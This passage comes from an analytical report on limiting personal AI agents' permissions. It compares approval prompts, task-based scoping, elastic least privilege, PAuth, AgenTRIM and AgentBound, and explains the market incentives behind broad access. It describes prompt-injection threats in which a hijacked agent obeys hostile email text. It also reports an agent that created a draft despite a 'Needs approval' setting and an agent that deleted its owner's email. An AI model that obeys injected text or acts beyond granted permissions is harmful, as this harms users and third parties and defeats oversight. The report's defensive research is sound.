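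Some coding tools let people approve a whole session at once, which is an even larger decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" reduces fatigue by silently widening what the agent may do. A correctly configured sandbox still limits the agent when approval is automatic.

### Approving a plan

People can judge a plan more meaningfully than a single command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. This is good evidence that people read plans more closely, though many rejections are probably about the approach to the work rather than safety.

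In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with a simulated agent on six everyday tasks, including flight bookings and credit card payments. Depending on the group, participants could correct the agent's plan, its individual steps, or both. Their involvement helped fix faulty plans and errors in carrying them out. But it also took considerable mental effort, sometimes made a plan worse, and did not help them learn when to trust the agent. Plausible plans led them to trust wrong results.

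In the dinner example, the agent might plan to find a free evening, look up the friend's address and send an invitation, and a user could easily check those steps. Approving the plan would protect the user from the stranger's email only if software then restricted the agent to those steps, as CaMeL does. Otherwise the agent could read the email's hostile instructions after the user approved the plan, and follow them.

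Asking users to confirm actions during a task, rather than only at the end, may also help. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred this approach, but their preference does not show that they caught more mistakes.

### Undo, time limits and presets

Undo lets the agent act first and gives the user a chance to reverse the result. Yan suggests a short countdown before a reversible action, with a button to cancel the action or undo it afterwards. Developers seem to want something similar. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of those who answered wanted agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

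None of these studies tested whether undo prevents harm. Undo would help with accidents like the loss of Summer Yue's email if the agent moved messages to a recoverable folder and the user noticed in time, but it would not help with leaks. An agent space could therefore let the agent file, label and draft freely, and prompt the user only before it sends data out or deletes it permanently. People would then see fewer prompts, all for actions they could not reverse.

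Time limits reduce the damage from a careless approval, because the access ends even if the user forgets about it. Many products make access hard to withdraw. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. In May and June 2026, they found no way to withdraw access to a folder within a session in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Reopened sessions also kept the access.

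None of these studies measured how people respond to time limits, so the evidence for such limits shows only a gap in current products. Access that expires too soon would also bring back the prompts that wear people down. Ending access when the task is finished avoids this for a one-time task, such as a dinner invitation, but works less well for an agent that sorts mail every morning.

Presets spare people from having to choose, and they work best where people agree. Wu and colleagues found broad agreement about access to information on hobbies and music but strong disagreement about account credentials, driving licences and Social Security numbers, so a preset would match people's wishes most reliably for the least sensitive information. *PrivacySIM* concludes from the same data that permissions should fit each person and situation instead of following one global default.

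A preset can protect people even if it doesn't match everyone's wishes. In Yan's simulation, blocking all access to private information would have protected participants better than the rules most of them chose. On a real mailbox, the same preset would stop the agent from reading mail, so people would need an easy way to let it into one account or folder. This preset would follow Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep access off by default.

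A permission setting has to do what its label suggests. When Michael and Roesner set Claude's email tool to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking and explained that it had inferred permission from their request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted to approve every draft could not do so.

### What imaginary accounts cannot show

Participants in Wu and colleagues' study had no bank balance or private letters at stake, so they may have granted more access than they would to their own data. But the repeated warnings and privacy questions may have made them more careful than someone trying to book a flight before a meeting. The study cannot show which effect was stronger.

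Participants also lost nothing by refusing. With a real account, a person who withholds a passport number sees the booking fail, and may grant everything the next time. An 18-minute session can't show this, how people stop paying attention to prompts after weeks of harmless ones, or whether they remember to withdraw permissions they no longer need. The requests for unnecessary data came from the researchers, whereas a real attacker could write a convincing reason for asking.

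People's stated preferences only weakly predict what they do, even within a simulation. Yan asked participants in advance how they wanted an agent to handle certain actions. Participants who had answered "never" were later prompted to approve that same unrequested action in 56 cases, and they approved it in 24. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, while 36% of consumers in Menlo's report had already connected their email. These are different groups, so the figures do not contradict each other, but they are a reason to be cautious about designing permissions from stated preferences.

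The usage data from real sessions comes from programmers running Claude Code. Their experience probably helps them understand a command, so their choices are weak evidence of how someone with no technical training would respond when an agent asks to read a folder of family letters.

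## Working out an agent's permissions from its task

People approve too much when an agent asks for access, and the rules they set in advance are often weak. Software could instead read each request from the user and issue only the permissions it implies. To arrange a dinner, for example, the agent would get access to the user's free evenings, the friend's address and the menu, without the user configuring anything. This differs from predicting a user's answer from past choices because the permissions depend on what the task needs. Provos planned something similar for IronCurtain, within the limits of the user's constitution.

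### Role, task and policy

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested the idea on office work. The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The role check allows only permissions on a fixed list for the employee's department. For the task check, a small language model reads the task description and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. A risky permission requires a higher estimate than a harmless one. The policy check bans certain pairs of permissions, using rules based on the company's written policy. For example, an agent that can read uploaded files loses the ability to contact websites, because it could otherwise send a confidential file out.

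The data consisted of 600 model-written tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan trained the small model, called a classifier, on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

To compare the checks, Noyan gave each permission one to three points according to its risk. An agent with all 15 permissions has 31 points of access.

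| Checks applied | Access removed, weighted by risk | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Role | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role and task | 84.4% | 23% |
| Role, task and policy | 84.4% | 23% |

Every task in the data was legitimate, so none of these figures measures the share of attacks prevented. The middle column also counts removing needed permissions as an improvement, so a system that refused everything would score 100%.

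Even so, the classifier left little excess access. With all three checks, the agent kept an average of 4.85 points per task, about half a point of which was for permissions the task did not need. With the role check alone, it kept 22.35 points.

However, nearly a quarter of the tasks would have failed or required someone to grant more access. Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be denied a permission they needed, and precision had to be at least 0.90, meaning that at least 90% of grants were correct on average across the permissions. No version of the system met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, denied a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unneeded one in 42%. The small classifier's figures at the same confidence thresholds were 21% and 23%.

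Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to permissions that are too coarse. Permission to read a database, for example, covers both harmless and confidential records, and it accounted for about a third of the excess risk. Gmail would have the same problem, because even a perfect classifier would have to grant access to the whole mailbox to let the agent read the friend's reply.

The policy rules added nothing because the classifier never granted a banned pair of permissions. Noyan also tested the rules without the classifier, as if an attacker had got past it. The rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of three departments' access, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from a banned pair, but the rules removed it because the department's list contained both. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only after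 an agent has used the first, but has not tested this.

### What withholding a credential can guarantee

Noyan argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable the agent is. This is true of that particular credential, and it gives withholding credentials an advantage over filters meant to recognise bad behaviour, since a more capable agent may learn to evade those filters.

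The protection is limited because a capable agent may find another credential, as the attacker's agent that probed Perplexity had done elsewhere. The agent also keeps the credentials its task requires, and a more capable agent could do more harm with them.

Noyan adds that the classifier, which took about 14 minutes to train, need not improve as agents do, because it assesses the user's request and not the agent's behaviour. That reasoning holds if the user writes the request, but Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant excessive permissions if an attacker has altered the task description. An agent that writes instructions for helper agents could also influence which permissions they receive, and a more capable agent might write more convincing instructions.

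### Access on loan

Noyan's system sets all permissions before work starts. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with little access and borrows more as it works. The owner limits how much it can borrow. Each loan expires and uses up part of a budget that refills over time. While planning, the agent sees how much of the budget each loan uses, so it can choose a method that uses less or return access early. If the budget runs out, the software that issues credentials withdraws everything the agent has borrowed.

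The cost per minute depends on the power of the borrowed permissions and how close the agent is to the lethal trifecta. The base cost is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or other people's access. This is multiplied by 1.5 if the agent has one of the trifecta's three ingredients and by 3 if it has two. An agent that has two cannot get the third. Repeated requests also raise the cost.

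Suppose a coding agent has to fix a public project after reading comments from strangers, which count as untrusted content. Read access counts as 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Read and write access together count as (1 + 3) × 3 = 12, because writing to a public project is also a way to send data out. The agent could read for 14 minutes to find the fault, then get write access for six. In the paper's example, this totals 93 units, compared with 240 for holding both permissions for the full 20 minutes.

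These numbers come from a short simulation with settings chosen for illustration, and the proposal reports no experimental results. In the simulation, a hijacked agent gained access to eight private projects before its budget ran out, but the ban on the trifecta stopped it from publishing them.

That ban would be awkward for a personal agent because a mailbox is both private and full of untrusted text. Once the agent had read the friend's reply, it could not send an answer, even after giving up its access to the mailbox. The owner would have to approve an exception each time.

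Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested eight models on 544 scenarios. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could do the job, but the first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error. When each tool's description also listed its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, most models were less likely to use a powerful tool before they had tried the ordinary ones. The largest drop was for Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4% of scenarios to 19.1%.

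The costs mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Qwen3.5-397B still eventually used one in 73% of scenarios, compared with 77.2% without the costs. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege reduced this to 39.3%, and the share of tasks it completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used powerful tools too early even without the costs, so stronger models may benefit less. The experiment did not enforce a budget, so elastic least privilege as a whole remains untested.

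### Checking each step

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, which checks the details of every call. An OAuth scope can let an agent transfer money, but it cannot limit the agent to sending $100 to one person. With PAuth, the user approves a written task, and each online service has its own model translate the task into a short program. Ordinary software then works out from the program exactly which calls the service should expect.

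Suppose the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure so the agent cannot alter it. Chase then accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing the recipient of a payment. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and, when the tasks' wording specified every detail, let all 100 tasks run without a permission prompt. With the original wording, only 71 ran without one. One of the other 29 asked the agent to add a colleague to "the necessary channels" without saying which channels those were.

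When PAuth stops a call, it asks the user whether to allow it, so any of the 634 calls that the user approved would still have gone through, though the prompts do show the exact amount and recipient. PAuth would probably also ask the user to approve a dinner invitation that the agent worded itself, because it cannot predict text that a model writes.

AgenTRIM (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) limits which tools an agent can use at each step. By default, tools that only read are low-risk and tools that change something are high-risk. While the agent is reading, it has all the low-risk tools and no others. When it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just the tools for those calls, and a second model decides whether each call fits the task. In 629 attacked versions of the AgentDojo tasks, attacks succeeded less often against AgenTRIM than against the benchmark's four built-in defences.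 The agent also completed more tasks with AgenTRIM than without protection.

AgenTRIM does little to limit reading. In the dinner example, the agent could search the whole mailbox, and the second model would have to detect any later attempt to send a tax return. That model receives a summary of the task's progress based partly on what the tools returned, so hostile text could influence its decision.

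A simpler defence built into AgentDojo has a model choose the tools for the whole task before the agent starts. According to *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), 6.5% of attacks succeeded against it in tests with GPT-4o, an older model. Without an attack, the agent completed 69.7% of tasks.

### Permission lists for tools

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) works out permissions from a tool's code instead of the user's request. The paper applies this method to 296 popular MCP servers. A model reads each server's code and documentation and lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. The server then runs in a container that blocks all other access.

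Bühler and colleagues sent 96 of the lists to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% of the lists correct without changes. The container added an average of 0.6 milliseconds and blocked most of the attacks tested. In one attack, a malicious server advertised as a tool for looking up places on Google Maps secretly contacted a different address.

This resembles the phone permissions that Christodorescu and colleagues found unsuitable for agents. It suits MCP servers better because a server such as a mapping tool does a fixed set of things. But the user still has to approve the particular folders and web addresses. AgentBound also cannot prevent misuse of access a tool legitimately has, such as a mail tool sending a permitted kind of message to the wrong person.

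### Objections and replies

**Requests are ambiguous.** Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem, since OAuth grants too much even when a request is clear. They suggest that the agent restate the task in full and ask the user to confirm it. Their reply is a good defence of PAuth against OAuth, but the user would have to notice if the restated task contained the stranger's address instead of the friend's.

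Even a clear request may not have a single right set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish. It found that 3.2% of Google tasks and about 30% to 33% of tasks using Microsoft Graph (which connects software to Outlook and other Microsoft services) could be done with more than one minimal set of permissions, each allowing different actions. Better models may not solve this. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites tests in which leading models both withheld access that a task needed and granted access it didn't need.

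**An agent may need more access partway through a task.** If the restaurant turns out to be full, the agent may need to search the web for another. Elastic least privilege would grant that access temporarily, and AgenTRIM reconsiders the agent's tools at every step. PAuth would ask the user. By this point the agent may have read hostile text, so it can be hard to tell a real need from an injected one.

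**Manipulated text may widen the agent's permissions.** The best defence is to set permissions before the agent reads anything untrusted. One of the methods tested in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents. PAuth has the user sign the task and gives the models that translate it no outside content. Setting permissions first works well for the dinner invitation, but not for a request such as "do what the landlord's email asks", because the details the software needs are in the email.

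Another approach is to test whether a permission was necessary. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for hostile instructions in the project files that guide coding agents. The system removes one permission at a time and reruns the task. If the result still passes its tests, the permission was unnecessary and the system flags the file. This suits code, which can run repeatedly in a test environment, but not tasks such as emailing a friend, where each rerun would send another message.

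**Harmless permissions can combine into harmful ones.** Noyan's policy rules and the ban in elastic least privilege both address this within one agent, but neither is enough when agents work together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* therefore counts an agent's permissions together with those of other agents it can influence, for example by writing to a file they read. It treats any direct conversation between agents as influence in both directions, because a helper agent's answer can carry a prompt injection. This is a cautious way to find risky combinations, but the theory has not been tested experimentally. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists limits on combined permissions among the main unsolved problems.

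Some tasks, such as answering the friend's reply, also need the dangerous combination, so even permissions that match the task perfectly would not remove the risk.

### What a fair test should measure

A system that refuses everything stops every attack, so a fair test has to measure both how many attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks the system refuses. It should also measure how often the user has to step in and how much time the checks add.

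| System | Attacks | Legitimate work refused | User burden | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-based scoping | Not tested | 23% of tasks denied a needed permission | Not measured | Not measured |
| Elastic least privilege | Simulated example only | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| PAuth | All 634 off-task calls referred to the user | None of 100 detailed tasks prompted the user, but 29 of 100 did in their original wording | Counts the calls users would otherwise have to approve, without testing users | Not measured, but models cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task |
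| AgenTRIM | Measured on AgentDojo | Measured as tasks completed | Not measured | Measured |
| AgentBound | Most tested attacks blocked | 80.9% of reviewed lists correct | Not measured | 0.6 milliseconds on average |

These numbers cannot be used to rank the systems, because they come from different tasks and measure different things. For example, PAuth was tested against altered calls that the researchers wrote, while AgenTRIM was tested against hostile text meant to mislead a model.

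A test should also separate working out permissions from enforcing them. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests credentials limited to one task, but the researchers supplied each task's permissions. Success in that test shows only that a service can enforce narrow permissions, since software didn't have to work them out from a sentence describing the task.

The largest gap is the lack of evidence from users. None of these evaluations observed whether people respond to a refusal by approving one more permission, doing the job by hand or turning the system off.

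## Product launches and the commercial pressure for broad access

Software that limits an agent's access to what its task requires exists mainly in research prototypes, and many of the agents people install can reach far more than they need. One explanation is economic. Buyers can immediately see whether an agent arranges a dinner, but they can hardly judge how safely it does so. The first popular product may gain a lasting lead, and people other than its maker bear much of the harm when it goes wrong.

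### Why insecure products can win

*Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, blamed insecurity on perverse incentives at least as much as on technical failings. Anderson described three features of software markets: a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy is expensive while later copies cost almost nothing, and switching products is expensive for customers. Together these tend to produce one dominant firm, so companies hurry to enter the market. Anderson considered it perfectly rational for them to think "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

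A dominant platform needs other companies to write software for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson observed that Windows NT's access controls were often irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator privilege. Agent makers have a similar reason to be lenient, because a skill or connector is easier to write if the agent can already reach everything.

The argument only partly applies to personal agents. An agent that has learned someone's habits and is connected to a dozen accounts is tedious to replace, which favours whichever company came first. But the maker or the user has to pay for the model's work on every task, so each extra customer adds costs that were close to zero for Windows.

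Anderson borrowed the point about buyers from the economist George Akerlof. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a market for used cars whose quality only their owners know. Quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *p* of up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. The average car is worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer, which is less than the price. No car sells at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

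Suppose that confining an agent properly costs its maker $2 a month per customer, and that customers would pay $5 for the protection. If customers cannot tell whether an agent is really confined, a maker that falsely claims to confine its agent can charge the same price and keep the $2. The comparison with cars is inexact because a maker may not know how its agent will respond to the next prompt injection, but it does know which protections are off by default, and most buyers never check.

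Anderson compared how countries decided whether the bank or the customer paid for a disputed cash withdrawal. In the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

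The owner of a hijacked agent is in much the same position as the British bank customer. If the agent forwards a password reset to a stranger, the owner would struggle to show whether the fault lay with the model, the agent's software, the mail provider or a prompt the owner approved. Some of the harm falls on people who never chose the agent, such as the friend whose letters were in the mailbox. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's remark that people might spend $100 to protect their own computers but not $1 to stop those computers attacking someone else.

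### Recall: on by default, then off

Microsoft's Recall is an AI feature with very broad access to personal data, though it is not an agent. It takes a screenshot every few seconds and lets the user search everything that has appeared on the screen. Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a selling point of its new Copilot+ PCs, which were due on 18 June. The company originally planned to turn it on by default, according to Digital Trends.

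Before the launch, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont warned that Recall stored the text from these screenshots in a database that malware could steal. Willison (2024) linked to the warning on 1 June and noted that an attacker could now target a single file. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reports that Beaumont had tried stealing the data with ordinary data-stealing malware, which got it out before Microsoft's security software stopped the malware.

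That month, Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced that Recall would now stay off unless the user turned it on. To use it, people would have to enrol in Windows Hello, which recognises a face or fingerprint, and Microsoft would encrypt the search database. On 13 June the company also cancelled the broad release and limited Recall to volunteer testers.

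Microsoft made deeper changes to Recall's design in September. According to the company's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), Recall now processes data in a protected area of memory that even an administrator cannot read. A filter tries to leave out passwords and card numbers, users can remove Recall altogether, and an outside company tested the new design. Microsoft's David Weston told SecurityWeek that the company had never built anything so significant on users' own machines.

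Microsoft could turn Recall off by default by changing a set-up screen, and it announced this within four weeks of unveiling the feature, but the new storage took months. Technical difficulty may explain why the first version stored data badly, but not why Microsoft planned to turn it on by default. Engadget's *Microsoft's Recall and improved Windows search start rolling out* blames a rush to sell Copilot+ PCs and outdo Google and Apple. The timing fits, though Engadget was interpreting events without any record of Microsoft's internal decision.

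Recall reached Copilot+ PCs in April 2025 as an optional feature. A year later, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run it, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026). By then the researcher Alexander Hagenah had published a tool that copies Recall's screenshots once the user has signed in, without administrator rights. Microsoft replied that the tool crosses no security boundary. This is another case of ambient authority, since the tool gets the data by running under the user's account.

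Microsoft still advertises Recall. Windows Latest's *Microsoft says 2026 is the moment for AI PCs* (2026) reports that a February 2026 campaign promoted both Recall and the "highest standard" of Windows security. Microsoft has also begun testing a narrower app, Context Vault. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* says that users must install it from Microsoft's store and that it searches only what they have added by hand.

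Akerlof thought brand names could counter the lemons problem, because disappointed customers can punish a company by refusing its next product. Microsoft's Recall met a similar reaction before its general release, partly because anyone can understand a screenshot every few seconds. Few people would be as alarmed by an agent that holds the broader `gmail.modify` permission when `gmail.send` would be enough.

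### Comet and Atlas: agents inside the browser

An agentic browser has a built-in agent that can click, type and move between websites. If the agent shares the browser's logins, it starts with ambient authority over every account the user is signed in to, so it can reach a mailbox without the user connecting it first.

Perplexity released Comet in July 2025 to subscribers on its most expensive plan. In August, Brave published its prompt-injection attack on Comet's agent. Perplexity made the browser free for everyone in October and introduced its BrowseSafe filter in December. It had already responded to the flaw Brave found, but it expanded the audience while the general problem of prompt injection was still unsolved, as one would expect from the argument about early growth. BrowseSafe tries to recognise hostile text but does not reduce the number of accounts the agent can use.

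OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, for the Mac in October 2025. Its agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other programs on the computer. It paused on some sensitive sites, such as bank sites, so that the user could watch. The agent's access to online accounts was less restricted than its access to the computer, because it could act on sites where the user was signed in.

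Users could avoid this by choosing a logged-out mode. In its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, lists such modes among the ways to reduce leaks, since the agent works without the user's credentials. An agent in this mode could look up restaurants but could not send the dinner invitation from the user's mailbox. Atlas therefore let users give the agent access to all the open accounts or none, much as the Windows agent workspace offers one choice for six folders.

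The week OpenAI released Atlas, Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, wrote that prompt injection remained an unsolved problem. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might never be fully solved, and described training the browser's agent against an automated attacker. These warnings were candid, and a buyer who read them would have been better informed than Akerlof's car buyers. But a warning leaves users to decide how much access is safe, and the studies of permission prompts suggest that most people do this badly.

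### Three other explanations

Commercial pressure is not the only possible reason for broad access.

**Users may want broad access.** Security specialists told Goldman that OpenClaw appealed to people because it lacked restrictions. One of them, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University, said that more access makes such agents more fun and interesting, but also more dangerous. *Case Study* (2026), a guide for OpenClaw users from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also lists access to local files as a reason for the agent's popularity.

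OpenClaw is good evidence that broad access can arise without a sales target. It is free and began as a hobby, and its developers have kept the sandbox off by default since handing the project to a nonprofit foundation. However, a volunteer may also want a project to grow quickly.

The reaction to Recall is evidence on the other side, because many people objected to broad access as soon as they understood it. People can also want an agent to do something useful, such as arranging a dinner, without wanting it to have access to unrelated files like their tax returns.

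**Narrow access may be technically hard.** The Frontier Model Forum brief warns that permissions which expire after each task make agents less useful for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox. According to IMDA, standard ways to give agents fine-grained permissions are still in development. Automatic scoping also needs work, since Noyan's classifier often withheld permissions that tasks needed. But technical difficulty cannot explain why OpenClaw ships with its working sandbox turned off.

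**Account providers may not offer narrower access.** Developers can't request access to a single Gmail thread, because Google has no such scope. This explains much of the excess access to mail. It doesn't explain why agents can run unlimited commands on the owner's machine, or why an app such as n8n asks for permission to write mail when the user only wants it to read.

These explanations can all be true of the same product, and the public evidence does not show how much each contributes. Better evidence would look like this:

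| Explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Users want broad access | A trial that gives new users either a narrow or a broad default at random, with an equally easy way to change it, and records who widens their access and who leaves |
| Narrow access is hard | A count of the controls that already work in each product but are off by default |
| Providers do not offer it | A comparison of the scopes each app requests with the narrowest ones that would support its features, repeated after a provider adds a narrower scope |
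| Commercial pressure | Internal records of staff proposing a narrower default and managers rejecting it to protect a launch date or growth |

Companies could easily run the first test, since they already try out designs on random groups of users. If nearly everyone given the narrow default widened it within a week because their errands kept failing, that would count heavily against the commercial explanation. If most people kept the narrow default and were just as satisfied as those given the broad one, it would be hard to argue that users want the broad default.

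mnot (2026), in *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story*, offers an explanation that overlaps with all of these. The author, Mark Nottingham, works on web standards. He finds it understandable that companies do not want to constrain agents while everyone is still learning what agents are for. A restriction chosen now might rule out the use that later proves most valuable. This would lead to broad access even in a company that cared a great deal about security, but it also gives that company a reason to keep postponing limits.

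### When isolation sells

Several launches go against the economic argument. Microsoft shipped the Windows agent workspace turned off by default and put a blunt warning on its support page. Perplexity runs every Computer session in a microVM and promotes SPACE as a feature. IMDA mentions NemoClaw, NVIDIA's more secure version of OpenClaw, which suggests that OpenClaw's reputation created a market for safer alternatives.

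Perplexity is a useful case because it released both Computer and Comet, which differ in who would suffer from a failure. Computer runs untrusted code on Perplexity's own servers, next to other customers' tasks, so an escape would hurt Perplexity directly. When Comet misuses an open mailbox, most of the loss falls on the mailbox's owner. One would expect strong isolation in Computer and weaker limits in Comet, given Anderson's account of the banks. Perplexity may have had other reasons for the difference, since it is easier to put a new service in a microVM than to restrict an agent whose purpose is to use the sites its owner is signed in to.

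Microsoft's caution with the agent workspace came after Recall had embarrassed the company, and while the workspace was only a preview. Microsoft loses little by leaving a preview turned off when few people use it. Keeping the workspace off, or giving it narrow access by default, would be stronger evidence of its caution once the company depended on the workspace to sell computers.

Isolation is also easier to sell than narrow account permissions. A company can advertise that every task gets its own virtual machine, and the customer loses almost nothing because the machine starts in a fraction of a second. Advertising that an agent can't read most of the mailbox would mean advertising that it can do less. Customers may therefore reward sandboxing well before they reward limits on mail access.

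### Do businesses get the strongest controls first?

Tools for setting and enforcing detailed rules mostly go to organisations first, or only to them. Microsoft's Intune preview, with its read-only folders, and Anthropic's option to require approval for all of Claude's outgoing mail are for organisations. OpenAI gave Lockdown Mode to organisations in February 2026, about four months before it reached personal accounts. When Atlas launched, companies on OpenAI's Enterprise plan got it only if their administrator turned it on, whereas individuals could download it themselves.

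Anderson's paper suggests a cynical reason. Software companies often sell one program at several prices and disable features for customers who pay less. He quotes the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1849 that railways left third-class carriages without roofs to stop people who could afford second class from travelling third class. Roofs would have cost little. On this view, a company might withhold a read-only setting from home users to give them a reason to buy the business edition.

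Vendors also have more innocent reasons for giving businesses controls that home users lack. A company has staff who can write rules for agents, and it can refuse to buy a product that doesn't support them. Nottingham points out that contracts already govern how businesses and their suppliers treat each other, so agents can work there with a degree of trust that a home user lacks. Goldman's sources expected companies to adopt agents like OpenClaw much more slowly than hobbyists, which gives vendors a reason to build controls that would reassure companies. Evidence that a vendor was withholding protection from home users would have to include a finished control that costs almost nothing to offer and that home users could operate. The read-only folder comes close, but its business version is still a preview.

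Basic isolation does not follow the same pattern. SPACE protects individual subscribers, Recall's storage is encrypted on both home and business computers, and jai is free. In one respect Recall also protects employees from their employers, because an IT department can't turn on screenshot saving, though it can turn it off.

IMDA's advice illustrates the difference between the two groups of customers. IMDA tells organisations with critical systems to use enterprise-grade products with built-in identity management and data controls. It tells individuals not to use OpenClaw for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. A personal agent that manages a mailbox would lose much of its purpose if its user followed that advice.

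### What could change the incentives

| Measure | Who would have to act | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw | The people and organisations that run it | No |
| The consensus reached in Singapore in May 2026 | Developers, deployers and cloud companies | No |
| Procurement terms | A vendor that sells to the buyer | Yes, once they are in a signed contract |
| The US SAFE AI Act | Developers of AI models | No, it is a discussion draft |

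IMDA published its OpenClaw guide on 14 May 2026, applying Singapore's general framework for AI agents to one product. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, over 100 of them rated high and more than 10 critical. The guide recommends using a separate device or cloud machine, creating accounts only for the agent, and running several narrow agents instead of one "all-powerful" agent. It also tells users to test the restrictions by asking the agent to do something forbidden, such as opening a file it should not be able to read.

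This is sound advice, and the last item is unusually practical because it would reveal when a sandbox the owner believed was on is actually off. IMDA also argues that accepting the risks of broad access should be a deliberate decision, not the result of overlooked default settings. But the guide relies on each owner to correct those settings, so it cannot do much for people who never read it. The project could change the defaults once for everybody.

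At a meeting Singapore hosted in May 2026, AI developers, government institutes and academics agreed on who should isolate agents. According to the meeting's report on agents, the responsibility falls to whoever controls the product surface, meaning the part of the product that people use. A company that offers its own agent should isolate it. Otherwise, the responsibility falls to whoever deploys the agent and to the cloud platform it runs on.

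That rule is clear for Comet and Atlas, where Perplexity and OpenAI controlled the whole product. It works less well for OpenClaw. The person who installs it at home is the deployer and may have no cloud platform, so they could end up responsible for isolation. For home users, a better rule would make whoever sets the defaults responsible for them. The report also acknowledges that least privilege for agents is not yet an enforceable regulation.

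The Frontier Model Forum brief spreads responsibility even more widely, among developers, deployers, toolmakers, outside services and users. Each of them can do something useful, but when nobody enforces a shared duty, each party can reasonably hope that another will do the work.

A government or large company can require by contract that an agent be isolated by default and request only the permissions it needs. Such a buyer can also afford to inspect the product, which addresses the lemons problem, where buyers can't tell secure products from insecure ones. Home users would benefit only if the vendor shipped the same defaults to everyone. The contract could require this, though a vendor might prefer to maintain two editions.

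It also matters who inspects the product. Anderson contrasted two schemes for evaluating secure computers. Under the American government's Orange Book, the government tested products it would rely on itself. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory, and so had a reason to look for the most lenient one. The Common Criteria approach had not proved satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases Anderson worked on. A security label for agents would run the same risk if each maker could choose and pay its own assessor.

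The first remedy Akerlof mentioned was guarantees, which move the risk from the buyer to the seller. Legal liability moves that risk whether or not the seller offers a guarantee. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. The draft has one Republican backer, and even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

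As Transformer describes it, the clause would cover personal agents' harms to third parties, such as the members of the Australian gym whose places an OpenClaw agent took, but not the harm to Summer Yue, whose agent deleted her own email. The clause also concerns the model's developer, who may have had no say in what the agent could access. OpenClaw owners can use models from several companies, but OpenClaw's developers decided that commands would run without approval prompts.

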